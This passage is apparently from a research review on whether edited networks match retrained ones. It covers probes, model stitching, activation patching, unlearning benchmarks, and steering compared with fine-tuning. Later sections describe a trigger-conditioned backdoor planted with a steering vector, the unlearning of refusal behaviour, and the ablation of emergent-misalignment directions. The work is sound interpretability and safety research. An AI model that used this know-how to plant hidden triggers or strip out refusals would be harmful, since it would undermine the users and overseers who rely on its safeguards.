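They tested the method on pairs of models including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained independently but have the same width and number of layers. The probes predicted either the answer a model would choose to a multiple-choice question or the correct answer. Ordinary probes transferred between these two models with an average AUC of 48.0, where 50 is chance. With 300 anchors, the average rose to 94.0. The anchored probes also used every layer, while the ordinary probes used only one, but single-layer anchored probes did about as well in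 the wider study, so the anchors probably account for most of the gain. The two models therefore encoded the answers in related ways, even though ordinary probes did not transfer between them.

Probes may not transfer between models even in common coordinates. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct scored about 52 to 53 on GPT-OSS-20B. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78.5, so the information was present but the other probes could not detect it. Across the multiple-choice tests, probes for the correct answer transferred much worse into models that answered fewer questions correctly. A probe trained on a model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 on one with 70 billion, while transfer in the opposite direction scored 50.5. An edited network that pursues the right goal but is less competent might therefore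 fail the test for reasons unrelated to its goal, and testing in only one direction could hide this.

Relative representations also cause a problem when a network is edited with a steering vector. Activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are only 37 degrees apart. A probe trained on angles could therefore fail on the edited network even though an ordinary probe keeps the same AUC. Subtracting each network's mean activation before computing the angles removes this effect, but also removes any evidence of the steering vector.

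### Model stitching

The other remedy is to learn a translation between the two networks' activations. Model stitching runs the first layers of one network, passes the result through an added stitching layer, usually a linear map, and finishes with the later layers of the other network. As Klabunde and colleagues describe, researchers normally freeze both networks and train only the stitching layer to match either the correct answers or the receiving network's own outputs. They can also fit a linear map directly between the two sets of activations by least squares.

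Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps that convert activations between language models of different sizes, in both directions, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. Starting a computation in GPT-2 small and finishing it in GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Stitching Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B worked less well, giving a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone.

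A map of this kind allows a probe trained on one network to be used on another. On a pair of small Pythia models, a probe transferred this way did about as well as one trained directly on the second model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues translated vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, and found that they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A map that fits well on average therefore may not preserve the specific direction a steering vector relies on.

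A stitch can also succeed because the stitching layer is flexible. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitched image classifiers could be highly accurate even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspect that the stitching layer finds some other representation that yields the right answer, instead of reproducing the receiving layer's usual input. This is plausible, because the sending network has nearly computed the answer by a late layer, and the stitching layer only has to put it in a form that the receiving network will pass on. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, reviews research that has even stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

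This flexibility is a particular problem when comparing goals. Suppose one network seeks the cheese and another the corner, and researchers train the stitching layer until the combined network reaches the corner. The layer could learn to suppress the cheese signal, which is the edit whose effect the researchers wanted to measure. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues for combining functional measures with structural ones, which compare the activations directly. For maze networks, a reasonable precaution would be to fit the stitching layer using only activations, not the networks' actions, and freeze it before testing anything about the goal.

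### Information that is present but unused

A probe that transfers perfectly shows that both networks carry the information, not that they use it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained probes on a network similar to the one Bush and colleagues studied, using hard levels that need long-term planning. They then changed the activations just enough to change the probe's answer and counted how often the agent acted on the new answer.

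The F1 score in the table combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The agent resists changes that would make the level unsolvable, so for the best-case figures the researchers tried several alternatives and counted a success if any worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Agent follows the change, average | Best case |
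|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box is slightly easier to predict than the agent's direction, yet changing either usually made no difference. Only changing the boxes' direction had a strong effect. The next target, which sounds most like a goal, had the least influence of the four. The edits may partly explain the low figures. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the rest of the activations still contained the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

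Arghal and colleagues found an even wider gap in their language model. They moved the goal or the agent in a copy of the grid so that the two grids shared no best move, then copied activations between the two runs. Copying activations at any one of three layers changed the chosen move in 0 of 456 runs, although they could decode the goal's position from those same layers. Copying all the layers at once did change the move. The model probably spreads the information across many layers, so replacing it at one layer leaves enough of the old signal elsewhere to keep the move the same.

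### Exchanging activations

The stronger test is therefore to copy goal activations from one network into the other and see whether the second network's behaviour changes accordingly. This is called cross-network patching, whereas activation patching usually copies activations between two runs of the same network, as Mini and colleagues did with the eleven cheese channels.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with versions of it fine-tuned on other tasks. The models were told which object was in each of seven boxes and had to name the contents of one box. The original model was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. In the original, 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce its full performance. The same heads alone gave 72% to 73% accuracy in the arithmetic models.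 Those models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

Prakash and colleagues gave the original and a fine-tuned model the same text and copied activations in these heads from the fine-tuned model into the original, which improved the original's performance. This worked without fitting a map between the two models' activations, so the original's later layers could already use those of the fine-tuned model. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same kind of exchange to test whether one component of a specialised model can restore that model's control signal in its base model. Both studies compare an original network with a retrained one, and the first concerns a skill, so neither shows what would happen with a network edited to change its goal.

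If the networks don't share coordinates, the exchange needs a map. Grant learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates, and swaps only those. For a transfer from the retrained network R to the edited network E, with layers of equal width, the new activation is

h_new = Q_E⁻¹ [ (1 − D) Q_E h_E + D Q_R h_R ].

Here Q_E and Q_R are the rotations, which may also include an overall scaling, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for every other coordinate. Success is the share of new cases in which the receiving network behaves as it should if the swapped variable had the new value. The exchange has to work in both directions between the networks and also within each network, which makes the test harder to pass than stitching. In recurrent networks trained on counting tasks, the method showed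 that networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. This suggests that it could also detect two different encodings of a goal, but the rotations are fitted to behaviour and need testing on cases outside the training set.

When copying activations from a retrained maze network into an edited one, the two networks should run on mazes with the same walls but with the red cross in different places. If both networks go to the cross, copying activations on the same maze should change nothing, whether or not their goal representations match. With different mazes, the edited network should head for the cross's position in the retrained network's maze if the copied activations carry the goal in a form the edited network uses.

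Interpreting the result requires a baseline and a maximum for comparison. Suppose the edited network heads for the new place in 5% of mazes when researchers copy in unrelated activations, in 60% when they copy in goal activations from another run of the same network, and in 45% when they copy in goal activations from the retrained network. Copying from the retrained network then has (45 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 73%, of the maximum effect. The same exchange between two retrained networks would show how high a percentage to expect.

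Copying activations from the edited network into the retrained one is more informative than the reverse, because the edit's effects then have to work in layers that training has shaped for the target objective. An activation edit leaves all the later layers as they were in the original network, so replacing the whole edited layer with the retrained network's activations erases the edit and gives the same result as patching the original. That result would show whether the original's later layers can use the goal information in the retrained network's activations, but it would show nothing about the edit.

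Researchers should also copy as few activations as possible and avoid layers too close to the output, where the activations largely specify the next move and would lead almost any network to produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other hazards of patching. Copied activations may carry correlated variables along with the intended one, they may put the network in a state it never normally enters, and another circuit may produce the same behaviour regardless. A second circuit is a likely problem in the maze network, which seems to have several circuits for cheese.

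A failed exchange of goal activations is easier to interpret if the researchers also exchange something unrelated to the goal, such as the mouse's position, through the same map and at the same layer. If neither exchange works, the map or the layer is probably wrong. If exchanging the mouse's position works in both directions but exchanging the goal does not, even though goal activations can be copied successfully between runs of each network, the two networks probably encode their goals differently.

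## Retrained networks as the reference: evidence from unlearning

A similarity score between an edited network and a retrained one means little unless we know how similar two retrained networks are to each other. Researchers who study unlearning have measured this, because a retrained network is their standard of success. Suppose someone asks a company to delete their photographs after it has trained a network on them. Training a new network without the photographs is expensive, so the company would rather change the existing one, but it needs to know whether the result is as good as retraining. Papers on unlearning therefore routinely compare changed networks with retrained ones.

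Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual formal standard. Retraining with different random seeds gives different networks, so the standard compares two distributions. For every set R of possible weights,

Pr[retrained network in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned network in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two networks swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given network. The condition applies to weights, so a method that met it would match retraining internally as well as in behaviour. In practice, most studies only check outputs, such as accuracy on the deleted data.

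### How forgetting a class differs from changing a goal

Triantafillou and colleagues separate two aims that are both called unlearning. Untraining removes the effect of the examples in the forget set, so its reference is a network retrained without those examples. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole behaviour that the examples represent, so its reference is a network retrained without any example of that behaviour. If the forget set contains ten of the thousand cat pictures in a training set, the reference for untraining still recognises cats, probably including most of the ten, but the reference for unlearning does not. The two aims are the same if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, as when researchers delete a whole class of images.

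Changing a goal differs from both because it adds a new goal as well as removing the old one. For model editing, which replaces one fact with another, Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the reference could be a model trained on the desired facts from the start. The equivalent for goals is a network trained on the target objective. Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that a general ability, such as detecting edges, may come from so many examples that there is no natural subset to delete. The same may be true of a goal learned from reward, since the maze network's tendency to go towards the corner came from every maze it trained on.

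Leftover information also means something different when the edit changes a goal. Many researchers count it against an unlearning method if the network has supposedly forgotten aeroplanes but its hidden layers still separate them from ships. But a network retrained to go to the corner may still represent where the cheese is, and an edited network that does the same has not failed. A goal edit should be judged by whether that information still affects the network's choice of action. The unlearning studies are therefore more useful for deciding how to compare networks than for predicting how much of an old goal would survive an edit.

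Many unlearning methods involve a short run of further training, so they are not strictly edits. SCRUB, for example, trains a copy of the original network to disagree with it on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) is a true weight edit, because it shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, without further training.

### Ten retrained networks and a control

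In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used seven methods to make it forget one of the ten classes. They compared the resulting networks with a reference population of ten networks retrained without that class, each with a different seed. They kept another retrained network out of the reference population as a control, to check whether their tests would flag valid networks.

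They used six diagnostics, all at the last layer before the output. The first four were CKA and the shift cosine, each computed once on images of the forgotten class and once on images of the kept classes. For the other two, they split each activation on forgotten-class images into the part along the direction in which retraining had moved the average activation and the part at right angles to it, then computed CKA for each part.

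Using both kinds of score catches some differences that one alone would miss. Yong and colleagues give the example of two networks that are identical except that one adds the same vector to the activations of every forgotten image, and the output layer ignores that vector. CKA on those images would miss the difference, but the shift in the average activation would show it.

Ten networks form 45 pairs, which are not independent because each network belongs to nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore resampled the networks 10,000 times and rebuilt the range of scores among retrained pairs each time. They call a network inconsistent with retraining on a given diagnostic if it falls outside the range in at least 95% of resamples, and they report no sign of inconsistency if it does so in at most 5%. They treat anything in between as inconclusive. The test is one-sided, so falling inside the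 range does not show that the network has forgotten everything.

On forgotten images, the retrained networks had CKA scores of 0.78 to 0.84 with one another. The table shows results for the original, the control and five of the methods. POUR-P, an edit from *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), removes the component of every activation that lies along the output weights for the forgotten class. POUR-D briefly trains the hidden layers to match the result of POUR-P. Amnesiac also trains the network further for a short time. The last column shows how often a new output layer, trained on all ten classes, recognised the forgotten one.

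| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained, forgotten images | Shift cosine, forgotten images | Shift cosine, kept images | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | – | – | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 70.2% |
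| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 | 70.2% |

The control passed five diagnostics and was inconclusive on the sixth, the shift cosine on forgotten images. Six of the seven methods failed all six diagnostics. The seventh, POUR-P, failed four and was inconclusive on the two for kept images. Seed variation therefore does not explain the mismatch.

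Measured by CKA on the forgotten images, SSD closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original network and the retrained ones, and SCRUB ended up further from the retrained networks than the original was. But SCRUB moved the average activation in nearly the same direction as retraining did, and the probe recovered the forgotten class about as well from the SCRUB network as from a retrained one. SCRUB seems to have reproduced retraining's effect on the class as a whole, but not its effect on how the network arranges individual images within the class.

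The shift cosines for kept images need more caution, because they can be about 0.5 even if retraining has no systematic effect on these images. Suppose each network's average activation is a common centre plus a random offset from its seed, and the offsets e₀ (for the original network) and e₁ and e₂ (for two retrained networks) all have length s and are at right angles to one another. The shifts from the original, e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀, then have an inner product of s² and a length of √2 × s each, so their cosine is 0.5. The measured cosines among retrained networks ranged from 0.44 to 0.65.

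Much of the agreement between retrained networks on kept images may therefore come from subtracting the same original, and there may be little real change for an edit to reproduce. An edit that made only small, unrelated changes on kept images would have a cosine near 0 and fail this test even if nothing were wrong with it. The negative values for SCRUB and SSD are harder to explain this way. SCRUB also moved the average activation on kept images 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

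### Relearning speed

An internal difference matters more if it changes how the network responds to further training. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) each network needed to recognise at least 90% of new images of that class.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on kept classes at that point |
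|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than any retrained network and did less damage to the other classes, which suggests that some of the old knowledge had survived. SCRUB was fastest, but its accuracy on the kept classes had fallen to zero. A network that labelled every image an aeroplane would pass the 90% threshold for aeroplanes, so SCRUB's speed is poor evidence that it kept any of the old knowledge.

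A large internal distance from retraining does not imply fast relearning. Amnesiac was much further from retraining in CKA than SSD or POUR-D, yet none of its three runs relearned the class within the time allowed. Three of the ten retrained networks also failed to relearn it. If Amnesiac networks were as likely to relearn as retrained ones, all three runs would still fail about 7% of the time by chance, so Amnesiac could be behaving like retraining on this test.

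Relearning speed also depends on things other than memory. Take a one-dimensional version of the copying network from earlier, whose output is w₂w₁x. If g is the slope of the error with respect to the product w₂w₁, and η is the step size, one gradient step changes the product by about −ηg(w₁² + w₂²). The sum w₁² + w₂² is 2 if both weights are 1, and about 9.1 if they are 3 and 1/3. The two networks compute the same function, but the second initially learns about 4.6 times as fast. A fair test would therefore also measure how quickly each network learns a class that none of them has seen.

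Researchers could adapt the test to goals by fine-tuning an edited maze network and several retrained ones on the old objective and counting the steps until the old goal returned. They would need to check that the mouse could still get through mazes, or they might repeat the problem with SCRUB, and to train the same networks on an unrelated third objective. If the edited network were unusually quick to return to the old goal but not to learn the third objective, it would probably have kept some of what it had used to pursue the old goal.

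### Two readings of the mismatch

Yong and colleagues conclude that many methods achieve only "apparent forgetting". Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found a similar mismatch but drew a different conclusion. They removed the influence of 3,000 training images, rather than a whole class, from transformer-based image classifiers. Their aim was therefore untraining, and a retrained network could still recognise many of the deleted images, including about 70% of those from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

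One of their methods, NegGrad+, increases the error on the deleted images while continuing to train on the rest. In its best setting on CIFAR-100, it came within one percentage point of the retrained network's average accuracy on deleted, kept and new images. But when Zhao and colleagues used CKA to compare such networks layer by layer, they found that the unlearned network was not necessarily closer to the retrained one than the original was. They infer that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the retrained network's internals.

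Both readings have some support. In theory, networks with similar outputs can have very different hidden layers, which supports Zhao and colleagues, as does the Amnesiac result. But they give no range of CKA scores for networks retrained with different seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is ordinary variation. Yong and colleagues report that range, and they also found faster relearning in two of the methods that fell outside it.

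The networks in their reference population differ only in seed. A network retrained with another optimiser or learning rate would be just as valid a reference, but it might also fall outside the range. Falling outside the range therefore shows that a network differs from those produced by one training recipe, but not that it retains information about the forgotten class.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations with a sham edit, in which they apply the unlearning method to a network that never trained on the class. That network has nothing to forget, so any departure from the reference range would be a side effect of the method. If the same method moved the original network much further outside the range, the extra distance would be better evidence of surviving knowledge. The equivalent for goals would be to apply the edit to a network already trained on the target objective.

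### What a probe recovers from a retrained network

A probe tests for the forgotten class more directly than CKA does. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the hidden layers of unlearned networks and trained a new output layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. One unlearning method trained a CIFAR-10 network on random labels for the forgotten images. The network's accuracy on those images was then zero, but the new output layer recognised 92.5% of them, compared with 94.0% for the original network.

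High probe accuracy is evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on retrained networks. With a new output layer, the retrained network recognised 77.4% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10, although it had never been trained on that class. On CIFAR-100 it recognised 85.2%, compared with 75.0% for the original network. Features learned from other classes are often enough to pick out a new one. Some unlearned networks scored below the retrained one on CIFAR-10, including NegGrad+ at 67.1%.

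The comparison also has to be made within one study. Yong and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset, but their probe recovered only 45.1% of the forgotten class from a retrained network. The gap may be due to differences in how the two groups trained their probes and chose the forgotten classes. SSD's 70.2% looks like a residue against the first group's baseline, but would look like thorough forgetting against the second group's.

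Gao and colleagues trace much of the apparent forgetting to the output layer. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for each class cluster around their mean, and the output weights for that class point towards the mean. Let μ be the mean for the forgotten class, measured from the average over all classes. The network's score for that class on a typical image of it is proportional to μ·μ, which is large. In an idealised model, they show that increasing the error on the forgotten class changes its output weights to −(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1. The score becomes −(1 − γ)μ·μ, so the network no longer chooses the class, although the activations for the class still cluster together.

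To test this, they applied the unlearning methods to the output layer alone, which left the hidden layers identical to those of the original network. NegGrad+ applied this way gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93.1% on the kept classes, compared with 0% and 92.9% when applied to the whole network.

Gao and colleagues then tied the output weights to the class means, so that a method could no longer succeed just by turning the weights around. With this change, the UNSIR method reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2% and kept 91.8% accuracy on the other classes. They count this as better forgetting than retraining achieves. But if the aim is to match retraining, 31.2% is as much a mismatch as 92.5%. The same issue arises when the reference is a network retrained on a changed goal, because an edit could remove information about the cheese that a network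 trained to seek the corner would have kept.

### An edit that comes closer

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, report a weight edit that comes closer to retraining without any further training. For each layer with weights W, they calculate the part of the weights that serves the forgotten data:

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Here Σ⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x for the forgotten data, Σ⁻ is the same sum for the kept data, and † denotes a generalised inverse. They then replace W with W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit. If the two sums share the same principal directions and α = 1, the edit removes 90% of the layer's response along a direction where the forgotten data supply 90% of the total, and 10% along one where they supply 10%.

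Among the methods Kwon and colleagues compared, the edited CIFAR-10 network with α chosen by search had the highest CKA with the retrained network. This does not show that it falls within the range of variation among retrained networks. The tuned edit was also further from retraining than the edit with α = 1 on NMI, which they use to detect structure that the forgotten data leave in the hidden layers. NMI was 0.410 for the retrained network, 0.379 for the edit with α = 1 and 0.611 for the tuned edit. Choosing the edit by its behaviour brought its accuracy closer to the retrained network's but made this aspect of its internals less similar.

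POUR-P shows a similar disagreement between measures. Of the seven methods that Yong and colleagues compared, it had almost the highest CKA with the retrained network on forgotten images, but also the highest probe accuracy. The geometry of the projection may explain this. In the idealised picture that Le and colleagues use, the projection moves the forgotten class to the origin and leaves the other classes spread out around it, so a new output layer can recognise the forgotten class by its position near the origin.

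### Why training history matters

All these comparisons assume a definite retrained network to aim for. Language models complicate this because they are trained in stages, such as learning to follow instructions and then to refuse harmful requests, and the order of the stages affects the result. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

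Their proof concerns a linear model with weights θ and more weights than data points. They train one copy on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A, with a penalty in each stage for moving far from the previous weights. The two copies end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples, with inputs X and targets y, by gradient ascent, which takes steps of size η that increase the squared error:

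θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθₜ₋₁ − y)

Subtracting one copy's update from the other's cancels y. If Δₜ is the difference between the two copies' weights after t steps, then

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

Any part of the initial difference that lies in a direction covered by the forget set grows exponentially. If M multiplies vectors in that direction by 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The copies' predictions also move apart. Suppose unlearning succeeds if the mean squared distance between a network's predictions and the retrained network's is at most ε. By the same measure, the predictions of two successful networks are at most 4ε apart, so at least one copy must eventually fail.

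The conclusion still holds if each copy is given its own retrained counterpart, trained in the same order, as long as gradient ascent runs for long enough. The distance between the two counterparts is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned copies keeps growing. However, people usually stop after a few steps, before the model breaks down, and the proof does not show whether the conclusion holds by then.

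Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one in four stages: following instructions, learning facts about fictitious authors, solving mathematics problems and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or fourth and kept the other three stages in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals in the same way.

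In the smallest Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusing by 7.9 when the refusal stage came first, but by only 0.2 when it came last. Unlearning was slowest immediately after the refusal stage in all but one combination of model and method. The effect on mathematics accuracy also varied with the order of the stages, by more than 20 percentage points in some models.

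The order of training also affected how far the forgetting generalised. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two phrasings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in six orders, and then made it unlearn one of the phrasings. Only that phrasing became less likely in four cases, while both did in the other two.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the order of training, using only gradients from the forget set, and always matching retraining. The result does not cover methods that also use the kept data, such as SCRUB, or the addition of a fixed steering vector, which involves no gradient ascent. In the linear model, adding the same change to the weights of both copies would leave Δ₀ unchanged, so it would neither amplify nor remove the effects of history.

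The experiments measured only behaviour, but one finding is also evidence about internals. For two of the Llama models, versions trained in different orders made nearly identical predictions on the test prompts before unlearning, but their predictions diverged after the same unlearning procedure. Their weights therefore differed in a way that affected their response to unlearning but did not show in their earlier predictions. Two maze networks that both seek the cheese could likewise respond differently to the same edit.

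### Rules for a fair comparison

Comparing goals requires several retrained networks, and ten may be too few. If each network gets a single score, a new, valid network has a 2 in 11 chance of scoring outside the range of the other ten, because it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 takes 39 networks. This is practical for small networks, since Yong and colleagues trained all ten of theirs in about one GPU-hour. Researchers should also edit several originals trained with different seeds, because each edited network retains the peculiarities of its original.

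At least one retrained network should be kept out of the reference population as a control. The more diagnostics researchers use, the more likely a valid network is to fail one of them by chance. With six independent scores and a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range on each, a valid network would fail at least one 70% of the time. Running the control through the same tests helps estimate how often this happens in practice, and several controls would give a better estimate than one.

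Researchers also need to state which checkpoint each network started from. Yong and colleagues describe their retrained networks as trained from scratch, but also report that the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. This shared start probably explains why their shift cosines are meaningful, since those require shared coordinates. Pretraining can also make the test too easy. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, pretrained transformers retrained on CIFAR-10 without the deleted images still recognised about 90% of those images, so the original network was already close to the target. For a maze network, researchers should use separate reference populations for networks fine-tuned from the original and networks trained from scratch.

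Finally, the edited and retrained networks must behave alike. In the study by Yong and colleagues, UNSIR without the tied output weights had a CKA of only 0.017 with the retrained network on forgotten images, but its accuracy on the kept classes had fallen to 27.6%. We can therefore learn little from the low CKA except that the method had damaged the network.

Networks with equal accuracy can still produce different outputs. Yong and colleagues also ran an attack that uses a network's outputs to guess whether it had trained on an image. The attack scored 26.3% on the retrained control, 40.2% on SCRUB and 4.9% on SSD, although all three networks had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. Some of the internal mismatch may reflect these differences in output. Before comparing the internals of maze networks, researchers should match the probability of every action at each square, in mazes that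 separate the old goal from the new one.

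## Steered language models compared with trained ones

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. The studies relevant to this comparison concern refusals, translation, risk-taking and harmful advice. The work on harmful advice comes closest to goals, because the models behave badly on topics far from their training data. None of these studies tests for a goal representation like the one described for the maze network, so applying their results to goals is an extrapolation.

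### When a vector can replace a weight update

Run the original network and a fine-tuned copy on the same input x, and record the activations h_O(x) and h_R(x) at one layer. The difference

δ(x) = h_R(x) − h_O(x)

is the shift that would give the original exactly the fine-tuned network's activations at that layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* calls this shift the oracle. It always exists, but it can be different for every input, while a steering vector is the same for all of them. The best steering vector, in terms of squared error, is the average of δ(x), and the share of the squared shift that it captures is

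κ = ‖mean of δ(x)‖² / mean of ‖δ(x)‖².

If κ is 1, one vector reproduces the fine-tuned activations at that layer perfectly. The two networks could still differ in later layers, since fine-tuning may have changed those weights too.

A simple weight update can produce a constant shift. Let z be the input to a weight matrix W. The update ΔW = vuᵀ adds v(u·z) to the output, a shift along v whose size depends on u·z. If u·z equals 1 on every input, the update acts as a steering vector. If u·z equals 1 on some inputs and 0 on others, the update adds v only on the first group. LoRA, a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning, freezes W and trains a sum of a few such terms.

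An example adapted from *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* shows where steering and fine-tuning differ. A transformer block adds F(x) to the residual stream x, so the activations after the block are x + F(x). In the example, x is a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x). Fine-tuning the weight α on F gives x + αF(x). Adding a constant steering vector c gives x + F(x) + c, and steering that multiplies the activations after the block by β gives β(x + F(x)).

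| Input | Original | Fine-tuned, α = 2 | Constant vector, c = 0.5 | Multiplied, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

Fine-tuning shifts the two outputs by 0 and 1, so κ is 0.5, and even the best constant vector misses half of the squared shift. Multiplying the output gets the second row right but the first wrong. Fine-tuning this weight can't reproduce the multiplication either, because F(−1) is zero and no value of α changes the first row. In general, fine-tuning the weights on a fixed F doesn't change the x term, while steering after the block has to change x and F(x) together. In a real model the two terms may lie in different directions, which lets steering separate them, though possibly only with very large coefficients.

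Where the vector is added also matters. An MLP, the part of a block that processes each token separately, ends by multiplying features m by a matrix W_d. For small changes, fine-tuning alters the result by (ΔW_d)m + W_dΔm. Steering before the MLP produces only the second term, so the paper recommends steering after the block.

The same paper trained one vector per layer on six benchmarks. For four language models, average accuracy came within 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although one model fell 11.8 points short on one benchmark. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also trains vectors by reinforcement learning, to study what reasoning training changes. Such vectors are borderline edits, like the trained offset in the grid experiment by Poupart and colleagues. The benchmark results compare only accuracy.

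*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector v into a weight edit without any training. For each attention head or MLP neuron with weights W, it adds a multiple of v(Wᵀv)ᵀ to W. Given an input z, the component's output then shifts along v in proportion to v·Wz, which is how strongly the component already writes along v for that input. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens existing contributions, whereas steering adds the same amount of v whatever the input. As a result, the two interventions can leave quite different internals even though they use the same vector.

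### Fine-tuning that adds one direction

Some fine-tuning comes close to adding a single vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn facts their training data only implies. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities can later name the city and answer questions about it. A model trained to pick the riskier of two options, with neither labelled as risky, can later report that it takes risks.

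Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, in one version at a single layer, and recorded the vector that the LoRA adapter added at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. This shows that the vectors share a common direction, but they may still differ in length or sign, because cosines ignore length and the researchers took absolute values.

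A better test extracted one fixed vector from the fine-tuned layer and added it to the original model. On a task where the model had to identify an unnamed function, this vector matched LoRA at early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well. A constant shift therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what fine-tuning did on this task. For a model trained to choose safely, the extracted vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages.

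Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on three of the four tasks. The fourth was a backdoor, in which the model should take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still followed this rule almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector seems to change what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. A constant vector can therefore produce conditional behaviour, and the same mechanism could in principle make an agent pursue different things in different mazes.

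These results come mainly from training limited to one layer. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, the models showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks, so the match may not extend to less restricted fine-tuning.

### Different harmful data, nearly the same direction

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reviews experiments on emergent misalignment by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets. They computed a misalignment direction for each copy from average differences in activations. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings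 reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

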